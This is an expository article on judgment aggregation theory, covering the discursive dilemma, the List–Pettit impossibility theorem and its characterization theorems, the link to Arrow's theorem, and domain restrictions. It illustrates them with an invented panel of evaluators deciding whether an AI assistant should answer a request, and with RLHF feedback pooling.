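# Aggregating reasoned value judgments across many evaluators or AI agents

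## What does it mean to aggregate reasoned judgments?

Judgment aggregation is the task of combining several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments for the group. Panels of appeal judges, expert committees, company boards and legislatures all face this task. The theory of judgment aggregation, which draws on philosophy, law, economics and computer science, grew out of the discovery that a group deciding each question by majority vote can contradict itself, even if every member reasons correctly.

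Suppose that three evaluators must decide how an AI assistant should treat a request. The case is invented, and it applies to AI a pattern that legal scholars found in courts. The evaluators judge three statements:

- p: the user has a legitimate need.
- q: answering would do little harm.
- r: the assistant should answer.

All three accept that r holds if and only if p and q both hold. They differ on p and q.

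| | p: legitimate need | q: little harm | r: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three evaluators apply the shared rule correctly. Evaluator 2 sees a legitimate need but too much harm, and evaluator 3 sees little harm but no legitimate need, so both reject r. Yet a majority of two accepts p, a majority of two accepts q, and a majority of two rejects r. As a group, the evaluators hold that both conditions for answering are met and that the assistant should not answer.

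The group could avoid the contradiction by voting on only some of the statements. Under the premise-based procedure, the evaluators vote on the reasons, p and q, and derive r from the results, so the assistant answers. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on r and form no collective view of the reasons, so the assistant refuses. The verdict therefore depends on the procedure, even when the evaluators' opinions stay the same.

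When consistent individuals produce inconsistent majority judgments, the result is called a discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace the inconsistency to which evaluators make up each majority. Evaluators 1 and 2 form the majority for p, while evaluators 1 and 3 form the majority for q. Only evaluator 1 belongs to both, and one evaluator out of three is not a majority for r.

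With more premises, the split between the votes on the premises and the vote on the conclusion can grow wider. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three employees reject the sacrifice. A group that derived its decision from the votes on the premises would adopt a policy that none of its members supports.

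### The terms of the theory

List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, gives the field's standard vocabulary, and each term has a counterpart in the table.

A *proposition* is a statement about facts or values that a person can accept or reject. The *agenda* is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. Here the agenda is {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, r, ¬r}, where ¬ means "not". A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that one evaluator, or the group, accepts. Evaluator 2's judgment set is {p, ¬q, ¬r}.

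The list of all the evaluators' judgment sets is a *profile*, which the first three rows of the table spell out. An *aggregation rule* is a function F that turns each profile into one collective judgment set:

F(J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ) = J

where J₁ to Jₙ are the judgment sets of the n evaluators. Majority voting is one such function: the group accepts a proposition exactly when more than n/2 evaluators accept it. The definition leaves fairness aside. A function that always copies evaluator 1's judgment set and ignores everyone else also counts as an aggregation rule, and List's name for it is a dictatorship.

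A set of propositions is *consistent* if all its members can be true together. In the example, they must be able to be true together under the shared rule that r holds if and only if both p and q do. The majority's judgment set, {p, q, ¬r}, is inconsistent, but a group that checked its judgments only in pairs would miss this, because any two of them can be true together.

A judgment set is *complete* if it contains either the proposition or its negation for every proposition on the agenda. Someone who has no opinion about harm, and so accepts neither q nor ¬q, has an incomplete judgment set. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, points out that judging that something is not so differs from not judging that it is so. Requiring completeness removes this distinction, because an evaluator who does not accept q must then accept ¬q.

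The possible outcomes of the example differ on these two properties. Majority voting on every proposition yields a complete but inconsistent set. The conclusion-based procedure yields {¬r}, which is consistent but incomplete, since it includes no judgment on need or harm. The premise-based procedure yields {p, q, r}, which is both consistent and complete, but two of the three evaluators reject its verdict on r.

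Four complete judgment sets obey the shared rule: {p, q, r}, {p, ¬q, ¬r}, {¬p, q, ¬r} and {¬p, ¬q, ¬r}. Three evaluators can therefore form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. Majority voting produces a contradiction in only six of them, which are the six ways of assigning the table's three rows to the three evaluators. Real groups may fall into those six more or less often than this count suggests, because real opinions are not spread evenly over the possibilities.

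### Judgments, preferences and values

The evaluators' views on how the assistant should behave can be understood as judgments rather than simply preferences. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager distinguished the two in *Unpacking the Court* (1986), an article about courts with several judges, and the theory took its name from their phrase "judgment aggregation". In their account, a person who states a preference speaks only about her own values and is the final authority on them. If one diner prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong. But if one claims that meat is healthier and the other claims that fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and each has a reason to think again.

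The purpose of a vote depends on whether it aggregates preferences or judgments. Kornhauser and Sager contrast a parent who lets three children choose between the cinema and miniature golf with a racecourse that asks three stewards whether one jockey improperly cut off another. The parent wants the outing to reflect the children's preferences, while the racecourse uses the stewards' opinions as evidence of what happened.

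Like the stewards, evaluators who judge whether the assistant should answer have reasons that matter for interpreting their votes. Evaluators 2 and 3 both reject r, but they disagree about the user's need and about the harm. A vote on r alone counts them as agreeing and hides that each rejects the other's reason for refusing.

List and Pettit also distinguish judgment aggregation from preference aggregation, and judgments from degrees of confidence. Theorists of preference aggregation treat the issues before a group as independent, whereas the difficulty in judgment aggregation comes from the links between issues. As for confidence, an evaluator who is 60 per cent sure that an answer would do little harm must still accept that proposition, reject it or abstain. She may judge that harm is improbable, but that is a different proposition, which she again accepts or rejects outright.

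Preference and judgment overlap. Mongin treats a preference as a special kind of judgment, so preferring one long monthly meeting to several short weekly ones means judging that the long meeting is preferable. He also holds that evaluative judgments rest on factual ones, such as whether long meetings are tiring. A theory that considers only the final ranking leaves out those supporting judgments.

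People can accept or reject claims about values as well as claims about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of legislators who must judge whether an end is socially desirable, whether a policy is the best means to it, and whether to pursue the policy. The first judgment is evaluative, the second is largely factual, and both serve as premises for the third. List explains that accepting a proposition is usually interpreted as believing it to be true, but can also be interpreted as desiring it to be true. The formal definitions work under either interpretation because they depend only on which propositions can be true together.

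Kornhauser and Sager argue that a question can have a correct answer, in their sense, without any ultimate moral truth, provided that people share criteria for settling disputes. They add that even if basic values are arbitrary, people can still judge what follows from a given value. In the example, the rule connecting p, q and r is a shared criterion, so an evaluator who accepted p and q but rejected r would be making an error that the others could point out. This is a reply to sceptics who say that values are matters of taste on which nobody can be right or wrong. The reply is weaker if the evaluators disagree about the rule itself, because they then have no common standard for calling a conclusion mistaken.

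The yes-or-no form also has a practical drawback. Harm comes in degrees, and "little harm" leaves the cutoff unspecified. In an earlier version of the workplace case, the philosopher Philip Pettit has the employees count the danger as serious if the risk of electrocution exceeds a tolerable threshold. The proposition q needs a similar threshold. Without one, evaluators 1 and 2 might expect the same amount of harm and differ only over the word "little", yet the table would show them as disagreeing about q.

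### From the courtroom to a general theory

Mongin traces the problem's distant origin to the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who in 1785 analysed votes among candidates as the acceptance of propositions such as "A is preferable to B". Condorcet saw that the propositions accepted by majorities could be jointly inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Poisson (1837) and Vacca (1921) with discovering problems with the same structure as the one in the table. In 1952, Georges-Théodule Guilbaud extended Condorcet's reasoning from preferences to opinions of every kind. The present field began in American law schools, not with this early work.

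Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article ends with a criminal appeal before three judges. The defendant argues that his confession was coerced and that the jury was improperly selected, and either ground would be enough to overturn the conviction. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, judge B accepts only the complaint about the jury, and judge C accepts neither. If the court votes issue by issue, both complaints fail by two votes to one and the conviction stands, even though two judges would have reversed it. This is the example of the three evaluators in reverse, because the conclusion follows from either premise instead of requiring both.

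The better-known illustration, a breach of contract, appears in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and three judges divide on these points exactly as the evaluators divide on need and harm. Lawyers call the clash between the two ways of deciding such a case the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager proposed that the judges openly take a "metavote" on which method to use. Historians of the field disagree about dates. List places the contract case in 1986, while Mongin denies that the 1986 article contains the paradox at all. The criminal appeal on that article's closing pages counts against Mongin's claim, because it contrasts the issue-by-issue result with the verdict that most of the judges would reach alone.

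Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem can arise outside courts, in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and gave it its present name, the discursive dilemma. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because each of the group's options has a drawback. The group can follow its members' votes on every question and risk an irrational set of views, or it can keep its views rational and overrule a majority on some question. Advocates of deliberative democracy, who want citizens to debate reasons before they vote, had not settled whether the discipline of reason should apply to each citizen or to the group as a whole.

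List and Pettit then built the first formal model in 2002 and used it to prove that no aggregation rule sharing certain basic features of majority voting can always avoid the problem. Kornhauser and Sager had worried about two procedures that give different verdicts, but List and Pettit redefined the problem as a contradiction anywhere in the set of propositions that a group accepts. Mongin (2018) observes in *Judgment Aggregation* that this treats all propositions alike, so the theorist no longer has to sort them into premises and conclusions.

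The wider definition covers groups that disagree about the link between the propositions. List imagines a government that votes on whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether affording one means that it should spend more on health care, and whether it should spend more on health care. One third of the members accept all three propositions, another third accept only that the deficit is affordable, and the last third accept only the link between affordability and spending. Majorities then accept that the deficit is affordable and accept the link, but reject the spending, even though no outside rule required the members to accept the link.

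Mongin (2012) raises an objection to this generalization. In List and Pettit's formal version of the court case, the legal doctrine is one more proposition on which the judges vote. Mongin doubts that judges decide the law the way they decide the facts, and suggests that a doctrine may be a rule or a command, which is neither true nor false. The same doubt applies to the three evaluators. If their employer sets a policy that r depends on p and q, they apply it without voting on it. If the rule is only their shared opinion, it belongs on the agenda with the other propositions, and a fourth evaluator might reject it.

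### Where AI developers pool judgments

AI developers combine judgments at several stages of their work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a numerical score meant to reflect human judgment, and then train the original model to give answers that score highly. Other methods rely on a constitution, a written list of principles for training or judging a model. In one version, people supply the principles, and a language model uses them to revise answers and choose between pairs of answers.

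A rubric is a list of criteria on which a person or a model scores an answer separately, and a formula combines the scores. An AI judge is a language model that evaluates answers. Developers can put several judges on a panel and count their votes, or let several AI agents exchange arguments before the group settles on an answer.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) called on AI developers to learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences and judgments. They asked which people should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it. At the time, RLHF was the main method leading companies used to steer their language models. Conitzer and colleagues argued that when the people who compare answers disagree, fitting a single reward model already aggregates their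 views, but in an opaque or flawed way. Citing List and Pettit, they warned that naive aggregation can, among other dangers, lead to logically inconsistent conclusions.

Conitzer and colleagues also note that RLHF developers usually call the comparisons "preferences", even though they ask people which answer best meets a criterion such as being helpful or unbiased. By Kornhauser and Sager's test, a reply to that question is a judgment, since two people who give different replies cannot both be right. Collecting only comparisons of whole answers can therefore hide a discursive dilemma, because the data records raters' conclusions without their reasons. If three raters held the views in the table, the data would contain two votes against answering but not the majorities for p and q.

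## Why does voting on each proposition separately fail?

Changing the majority threshold or counting the votes differently is not a general fix for the contradiction the three evaluators reach as a group. The theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002 covers every rule that decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, holds all propositions to the same standard and gives all evaluators equal weight. For some combination of votes from consistent evaluators, any such rule will either produce a contradiction or leave a question unanswered.

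### The four conditions

The theorem covers every agenda that contains two logically unrelated propositions, p and q, together with p ∧ q, where ∧ means "and". The evaluators' agenda has this form because, under their shared rule, r is true exactly when p ∧ q is. In the version in List's survey, an aggregation rule for such an agenda must meet four conditions.

*Universal domain* requires the rule to work for every profile in which each evaluator's judgment set is consistent and complete. A panel does not know in advance how its members will disagree, so it has good reason to want a rule that works for any disagreement. List and Pettit point out that limiting the condition to evaluators who reason flawlessly makes their result stronger, because a rule that fails for these evaluators also fails for any wider class.

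*Collective rationality* requires the group's judgment set to be consistent and complete as well. List argues for consistency because nobody can act on contradictory judgments, and for completeness because a group usually puts a proposition on its agenda when it needs an answer. Pettit adds that people can contest or justify a group's decision only if the group's judgments are coherent. If the evaluators accept both conditions for answering and still refuse, a user who asks why will get reasons that support answering.

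*Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same if the evaluators swap judgment sets among themselves. The result may depend on how many evaluators accept a proposition, but not on which ones. This is the democratic idea that everyone's vote counts equally.

*Systematicity* has two parts, independence and neutrality. Independence requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the evaluators' judgments on that proposition. Neutrality requires the same pattern of support to have the same effect on every proposition, so if evaluators 1 and 2 are enough to carry p, they are also enough to carry r. List and Pettit defend systematicity as even-handedness between propositions, but they concede that it is demanding. A panel that obeys it must settle r without considering what its members think about need and harm, even though those are their reasons for accepting or rejecting r.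 Mongin finds little to recommend systematicity except that many voting rules satisfy it. He thinks independence is easier to defend, as a protection against manipulation.

Majority voting with an odd number of evaluators meets all of these demands except consistency. Requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity also treats all people equally and all propositions equally, but the group may then accept neither a proposition nor its negation.

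### The proof

Under systematicity, whether a proposition passes depends only on which evaluators accept it, and adding anonymity makes it depend only on how many do. Two propositions with equally many supporters must therefore both pass or both fail. The proof works by finding a profile where this is impossible. The neatest example is in Endriss's (2016) handbook chapter *Judgment Aggregation*.

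Let the number of evaluators, n, be odd and at least three, and let them divide as follows.

| Number of evaluators | p | q | p ∧ q | ¬(p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| (n − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Total supporters | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

With three evaluators, this is the profile from the example about the AI assistant. With five evaluators, two accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q and one accepts neither, so p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) each have three supporters.

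Since p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) always have the same number of supporters here, the group must accept all three or reject all three, and it contradicts itself in both cases. If it accepts them, it holds that p and q are each true but not both true. If it rejects them, it must accept their negations to satisfy completeness, so it holds that p and q are each false but that both are true.

The problem arises because the three totals are equal, not because (n + 1)/2 is a majority. It would also affect a rule with a higher or lower threshold, or even one that accepted propositions with few supporters and rejected those with many.

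The proof is shorter for an even number of evaluators. Let half of them accept p and the other half accept ¬p. Both propositions have equal support, so the group accepts either both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. List and Pettit acknowledge that ties like this might make their theorem look unsurprising. The odd case therefore matters more, since a proposition and its negation can never tie when the number of evaluators is odd.

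The proof also works if the agenda contains "p or q" or "if p then q" instead of "p and q". Saying "p or q" means denying that p and q are both false, and saying "if p then q" means denying that p is true and q is false. In each case the agenda still contains two propositions and their conjunction, worded differently.

None of the four conditions is redundant. Endriss notes that a dictatorship violates only anonymity, and a rule that returns the same judgment set whatever the evaluators think violates only neutrality. Both rules are useless as procedures, but there are less drastic ways to avoid the impossibility. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) value such theorems for showing which conditions a group has to relax if it wants consistent judgments.

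### Which agendas cause trouble

List and Pettit's theorem applies to a narrow class of agendas and assumes anonymity, a strong condition. Later theorists asked exactly which logical links between propositions cause the problem, and whether a group could avoid it by giving some members more weight than others.

The central notion is the minimally inconsistent set, a set of propositions that cannot all be true together but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. For example, {p, ¬p} is a minimally inconsistent set of two propositions, and the evaluators' majority judgments, {p, q, ¬r}, form one of three. An agenda is *non-simple* if it contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

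The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showed that majority voting among an odd number of people always produces consistent judgments on simple agendas but can produce inconsistent ones on any other agenda. Simple agendas are safe because any two majorities overlap. If majorities accepted two propositions that cannot both be true, at least one evaluator would have accepted both, so her own judgments would already have been inconsistent.

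For the unsafe half, suppose the evaluators split into three groups of nearly equal size, and each group rejects a different proposition from a minimally inconsistent set of three or more but accepts the rest. Each evaluator is consistent, because the set is consistent without the proposition she rejects. But fewer than half reject any given proposition, so every proposition in the inconsistent set gets a majority. The three employees who disagreed about the safety device divide this way.

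Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, expresses the same boundary in terms of the rule that links the propositions. Majority voting is safe exactly when the rule can be rewritten as a list of requirements that each offer at most two alternatives. Suppose evaluators judge only whether a request is dangerous and whether the assistant should answer it, and the assistant must never answer dangerous requests. Majorities cannot break this rule because it offers only two alternatives, that the request is not dangerous or that the assistant does not answer. The three evaluators' rule includes a requirement with three alternatives: the need is not legitimate, the harm is more than little, or the assistant answers. Majorities can break that requirement, as they did in the earlier example.

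Few interesting agendas are simple, and checking whether a large agenda is simple can be hard. Endriss reports that this check is among the hardest problems in a class that computer scientists believe lies beyond NP, which already contains many famously intractable problems.

#### Parity

Majority voting fails on a non-simple agenda, but a more unusual rule may still work. Under the parity rule, a group with an odd number of evaluators accepts a proposition if and only if an odd number of them accept it. This rule is anonymous and systematic. It is also complete, because exactly one of a proposition and its negation has an odd number of supporters in such a group.

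The parity rule fails in the example. Two evaluators accept p, two accept q and one accepts r, so the group rejects p and q but accepts r. The group therefore holds both that neither condition for answering is met and that the assistant should answer.

The same votes in the table can be applied to different propositions, where p is that the assistant should answer a first request, q is that it should answer a second, and r is that the two requests deserve the same treatment. Each evaluator's votes are still consistent. The first would answer both requests and treat them alike, while the other two would each answer one request and treat them differently. Majorities again accept p and q and reject r, which is a contradiction. The parity rule gives the opposite judgments, that neither request should be answered and that both deserve the same treatment, and these are consistent.

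Negating p and q in the set {p, q, ¬r} gives {¬p, ¬q, ¬r}, which is consistent under the original meanings but not under the new ones, because refusing both requests treats them alike. An agenda is *even-number-negatable* if it contains at least one minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. The original agenda has this property, but the agenda about equal treatment does not.

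According to Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, agendas without the property are rare, arising only when "not" and "if and only if" suffice to express all the links between propositions. Dokow and Holzman also consider the escape that such agendas offer unattractive. Under the parity rule, a proposition passes with one supporter out of three but fails with two. One way to exclude such rules is to require *monotonicity*, which means that if the group accepts a proposition and one more evaluator comes to support it, the group must still accept it.

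#### Chains of entailment

The remaining property of agendas matters when a group keeps independence but gives up neutrality, so that it may use a different standard for each proposition. One proposition *conditionally entails* another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, entails the second, and those other propositions do not settle the matter by themselves. In the example, p conditionally entails r with the help of q. An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other.

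The theory's original agenda is not totally blocked. Dokow and Holzman list all ten conditional entailments among p, q, p ∧ q and their negations, and none leads from a negation to an affirmative proposition. Someone who learns that the user has no legitimate need can conclude that the assistant should not answer. But the lack of need never helps her conclude that the harm is small or that the assistant should answer, whatever else she learns from the agenda.

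This gap allows a voting method that treats acceptance and rejection differently. Suppose the group accepts each of p, q and r only if every evaluator does, and otherwise accepts its negation. Everyone accepts r exactly when everyone accepts both p and q, so the group never breaks the shared rule. The method decides each proposition separately, counts all evaluators equally and always returns a complete judgment set. But it lets any single evaluator veto a proposition. In the example, the group would reject p and q even though a majority accepts each.

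The veto rule works only if the evaluators agree on how the three propositions are linked. Mongin shows that the court agenda becomes totally blocked once the judges also vote on the legal rule, and the evaluators' agenda has the same structure. Suppose that evaluator 1 accepts p and q but rejects r, because she rejects the linking proposition that r holds if and only if both p and q do. Evaluators 2 and 3 accept the linking proposition and reject p, q and r. Under the veto rule, the group rejects all four propositions. But if p, q and r are all false, the linking proposition is true, so the group has contradicted itself. The panel can therefore rely on the veto rule only if the employer fixes the link in advance instead of putting it to a vote.

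### Four theorems that mark the boundary

Four results together identify the agendas on which proposition-by-proposition voting fails. All four assume universal domain and collective rationality, but not anonymity. Two also assume *unanimity preservation*, which requires the group to adopt any judgment set that all its members share.

| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Only rules left |
|---|---|---|
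| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships |
| Totally blocked | Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | Dictatorships |

Nehring and Puppe proved the two results that use monotonicity, and Dietrich and List proved the one that uses systematicity alone. Dokow and Holzman proved the result that combines independence and unanimity preservation without monotonicity. Dietrich and List independently found the half of that result that establishes the impossibility.

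Under an inverse dictatorship, the group always adopts the opposite of one person's judgments. This cannot work for the three evaluators. For instance, the opposite of evaluator 2's judgments is that the need is not legitimate, there is little harm and the assistant should answer, which violates the shared rule. Since their agenda is non-simple and even-number-negatable, their only remaining option is a dictatorship, as the first row of the table shows. Giving some evaluators more votes than others therefore does not help a group that requires systematicity, unless one evaluator has all the power.

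With at least three evaluators, the results hold in both directions. If an agenda lacks the property in the first column, some other rule satisfies all the conditions. Theorists call these results characterization theorems because they identify every agenda on which the conditions clash, whereas List and Pettit's original theorem identified only some. Endriss illustrates the converse with an agenda that contains p, q and p ∧ q, plus an unrelated fourth proposition that keeps the agenda from being totally blocked. One judge could dictate the first three answers while the group settled the fourth by majority vote. This rule would satisfy independence and respect unanimity, even though no single person would dictate every answer.

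*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's analysis to rules that need not respect unanimous judgments. Filmus also published a version of his main results for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

### Why a dictator emerges

The example shows why mild-looking conditions about propositions lead to a dictatorship. The majorities for p and q have only evaluator 1 in common. If every pair of evaluators could make the group accept a proposition, the group would accept p and q, and consistency would require it to accept r. Evaluator 1 alone would therefore have to be able to make the group accept r. The same argument with a different arrangement of opinions would give evaluator 2 the same power. The two of them could then make the group accept contradictory propositions, so only one person can have that power.

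List presents the general proof in five steps, which extend this observation using winning coalitions. A set of evaluators is a *winning coalition* for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever all its members accept it and everyone else rejects it. Under independence, the winning coalitions for each proposition fully determine the rule. List proves the third result in the table, so he assumes a totally blocked and even-number-negatable agenda, independence and unanimity preservation. Let a, b and c be any propositions on the agenda.

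1. *Power travels along entailments.* Suppose that a conditionally entails b, and that the coalition C wins for a. Let everyone accept the helping propositions, let the members of C accept a and b, and let everyone else reject both. The group accepts the helpers, because they have unanimous support, and it accepts a, because C wins for a. It must then accept b as well. Only the members of C accept b, so C also wins for b.

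2. *Every proposition has the same winning coalitions.* On a totally blocked agenda, chains of conditional entailments run from a to b and back again. By step 1, every coalition that wins for a wins for b, and the reverse. Neutrality, which nobody assumed, turns out to follow from the structure of the agenda.

3. *A winning coalition still wins when it gains members.* Since the agenda is even-number-negatable, it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two particular members, a and b, are both reversed. Let the members of a winning coalition C accept a and reject b, let some additional evaluators reject both, and let everyone else reject a and accept b. All accept the rest of the set. The group accepts a, because C wins, and it accepts the rest of the set, so it must reject b. The people who reject b are C and the additional evaluators, who therefore form a winning coalition.

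4. *The overlap of two winning coalitions wins.* Take a minimally inconsistent set that includes a, b and c, and two winning coalitions, C and D. Let evaluators who belong to both accept a and b but reject c. Let those who belong only to C accept a and c but reject b, and let everyone outside C accept b and c but reject a. All accept the rest of the set. The supporters of a are exactly C, so the group accepts a. The supporters of b include all of D, so by step 3 the group accepts b. It must then reject c, which only the overlap of C and D rejects, and so the overlap wins.

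5. *One evaluator belongs to every winning coalition.* By repeating step 4, one finds that the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition. It cannot be empty, because the group would then accept a proposition that everyone rejects. So at least one evaluator, i, belongs to every winning coalition. Now take any set of evaluators that includes i. If it did not win, the remaining evaluators would have to win, since the group must accept either a proposition or its negation. But they do not include i, so they cannot. Every set that includes i therefore wins, no other set does, and the group always agrees with i.

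The other theorems in the table come from the same proof with fewer steps. Assuming monotonicity gives step 3 directly, so the agenda no longer has to be even-number-negatable. Assuming systematicity gives step 2 directly and makes step 1 unnecessary, so the agenda no longer has to be totally blocked. Step 4 needs only a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. Without unanimity preservation, the proof must also deal with inverse dictatorships.

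### Preference cycles as contradictory judgments

The inconsistency Condorcet noticed in votes among candidates is circular. Suppose one voter ranks three options in the order x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three voters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The pattern looks more familiar if each comparison is written as a proposition.

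| | x is better than y | y is better than z | x is better than z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

These are the same votes as in the example of the three evaluators, with the second and third voters swapped. The principle linking the propositions is now transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks x above y and y above z to rank x above z. Each voter's rankings satisfy this principle, but the majority's rankings violate it. Condorcet's paradox is thus a discursive dilemma about propositions that rank options.

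The two agendas differ in how tightly their propositions are connected. Of the eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, the evaluators' rule permits four. Transitivity permits six, one for each possible ranking of three options. It also allows any ranking proposition to be derived from any other through a chain of steps. For example, "x is better than y" implies "x is better than z" if y is better than z. "x is better than z" implies "y is better than z" if y is better than x. "y is better than z" implies "y is better than x" if z is better than x. This chain leads from a proposition to its opposite, whereas no chain on the evaluators' agenda leads from rejecting a proposition to accepting one.

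Dietrich and List prove that with three or more options, the ranking agenda is both totally blocked and even-number-negatable. The third theorem in the table therefore applies to it, which gives a version of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. Arrow proved that when a group ranks three or more options, only dictatorships satisfy a few modest conditions. The rule must accept every combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options based only on how individuals rank those two. For propositions, these conditions correspond to universal domain, unanimity preservation and independence, and the requirement that the group produce a proper ranking corresponds to collective rationality.

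The match is exact only if neither the individuals nor the group ever ranks two options as equally good, whereas Arrow's theorem allows ties. Mongin notes that theorists can derive the full theorem from results on judgment aggregation, but only by roundabout methods that may not appeal to specialists in voting.

It took several years to establish how the two fields are related. List and Pettit compared their theorem with Arrow's in 2004 and found that neither follows straightforwardly from the other. They derived a theorem about rankings that was weaker than Arrow's in that it required anonymity and neutrality and excluded ties, but it needed no condition about unanimous preferences. They also tried translating judgments into preferences by treating each possible judgment set as an option to rank. This requires each evaluator's full ranking, but her judgment set shows only which option she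 would put first. List and Pettit constructed rankings under which three judges face a discursive dilemma although one judgment set beats every other by majority vote, and different rankings under which the judges face a preference cycle but no dilemma.

Other problems of group choice have the same structure. In one that Mongin describes, each member of a population says which members belong to a certain group, and the population must combine their answers into one classification. If every classification must place at least one person inside the group and at least one outside it, the only rule that satisfies independence and respects unanimity is again a dictatorship.

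### How often the contradiction occurs

All these theorems establish that no acceptable rule of the relevant kind returns consistent and complete judgments for *every* profile. A single bad profile is enough to prove that. List and Pettit conclude that such a rule must fail in some cases.

In a simple model, the frequency of such cases depends on how likely evaluators are to accept each proposition. Suppose that each evaluator accepts p and q with the same fixed probability, and that all these judgments are independent. If the probability is 60 per cent, a panel of three that votes on every proposition will contradict itself about 12 per cent of the time. If it is 80 per cent, the panel will do so about 10 per cent of the time.

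Suppose each of 101 evaluators has a 60 per cent chance of accepting p and, independently, the same chance of accepting q. Majorities will nearly always accept p and q, but only about 36 per cent of the panel will accept both and therefore r, so the panel contradicts itself about 96 per cent of the time. If the chance is 80 per cent, about 64 per cent will accept both, and the panel contradicts itself well under 1 per cent of the time. Real evaluators' judgments of p and q are not independent, since a person who sees a legitimate need may also be quicker to think that the harm is small. The more the same people accept both premises, the less often the panel will contradict itself.

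## When can a group reach consistent judgments?

A group that wants consistent judgments has to give up at least one of the theorems' conditions. If the three evaluators give up only anonymity, the only voting rules left are dictatorships. They could instead rely on everyone to disagree only in certain patterns, leave some questions undecided, or let the votes on one proposition affect the group's judgment on another.

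### Disagreement along a single line

Universal domain includes profiles that a particular group may never produce. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) identifies a class of profiles for which majority voting always produces consistent judgments. These profiles are *unidimensionally aligned*, meaning that the evaluators can be placed in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it.

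To extend the invented AI assistant example, suppose five evaluators are ordered from the most cautious, A, to the most permissive, E.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: legitimate need | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| q: little harm | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| r: should answer | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The majority's judgments always match those of C, who stands in the middle. If a majority accepts a proposition, its supporters fill at least the first three places from one end of the line, so they include C. Conversely, if C accepts a proposition, so does everyone on one side of her, which makes at least three supporters. Since C's judgments are consistent, the majority's are too.

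The original three evaluators cannot form such a line. Each disagrees with the other two on one proposition and so would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. Evaluator 1 is the only one who accepts r, evaluator 2 is the only one who rejects q, and evaluator 3 is the only one who rejects p.

If the number of evaluators is even, two people are in the middle, and majorities accept exactly the propositions that both of them accept. The group's judgments are still consistent, and the group leaves a proposition undecided only when the vote is tied. List also proved that no other rule does as well on aligned profiles while satisfying anonymity and systematicity. For example, a rule that copied the second person from the left would not satisfy both conditions, because it could accept one proposition and reject another with equally many supporters.

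People can be aligned without agreeing on any proposition, as long as they agree on what divides them. List imagines a scale from most liberal to most conservative, on which each person has a position and each proposition has a threshold where acceptance turns into rejection. In the table, the threshold for p lies between A and B, and the threshold for q lies between C and D. Alignment resembles single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948 for votes among options on a left-right scale. Under single-peakedness, each voter has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side.

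Endriss suggests that restrictions of this kind on judgments lack the intuitive appeal of Black's condition. The example gives his doubt some support, because an evaluator who trusts users' motives may still worry a lot about harm, and there is no obvious reason why a single scale from cautious to permissive should govern both questions. Groups can relax the condition if their agenda covers logically unrelated topics, because each topic can then have its own line. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, give the example of a person who is left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones.

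#### Conditions without a line

Majority voting can also produce consistent judgments when no line exists. Dietrich and List call a profile *value-restricted* if every minimally inconsistent set contains two propositions that no evaluator accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one evaluator, so those two propositions cannot both pass, and the group never accepts the whole set.

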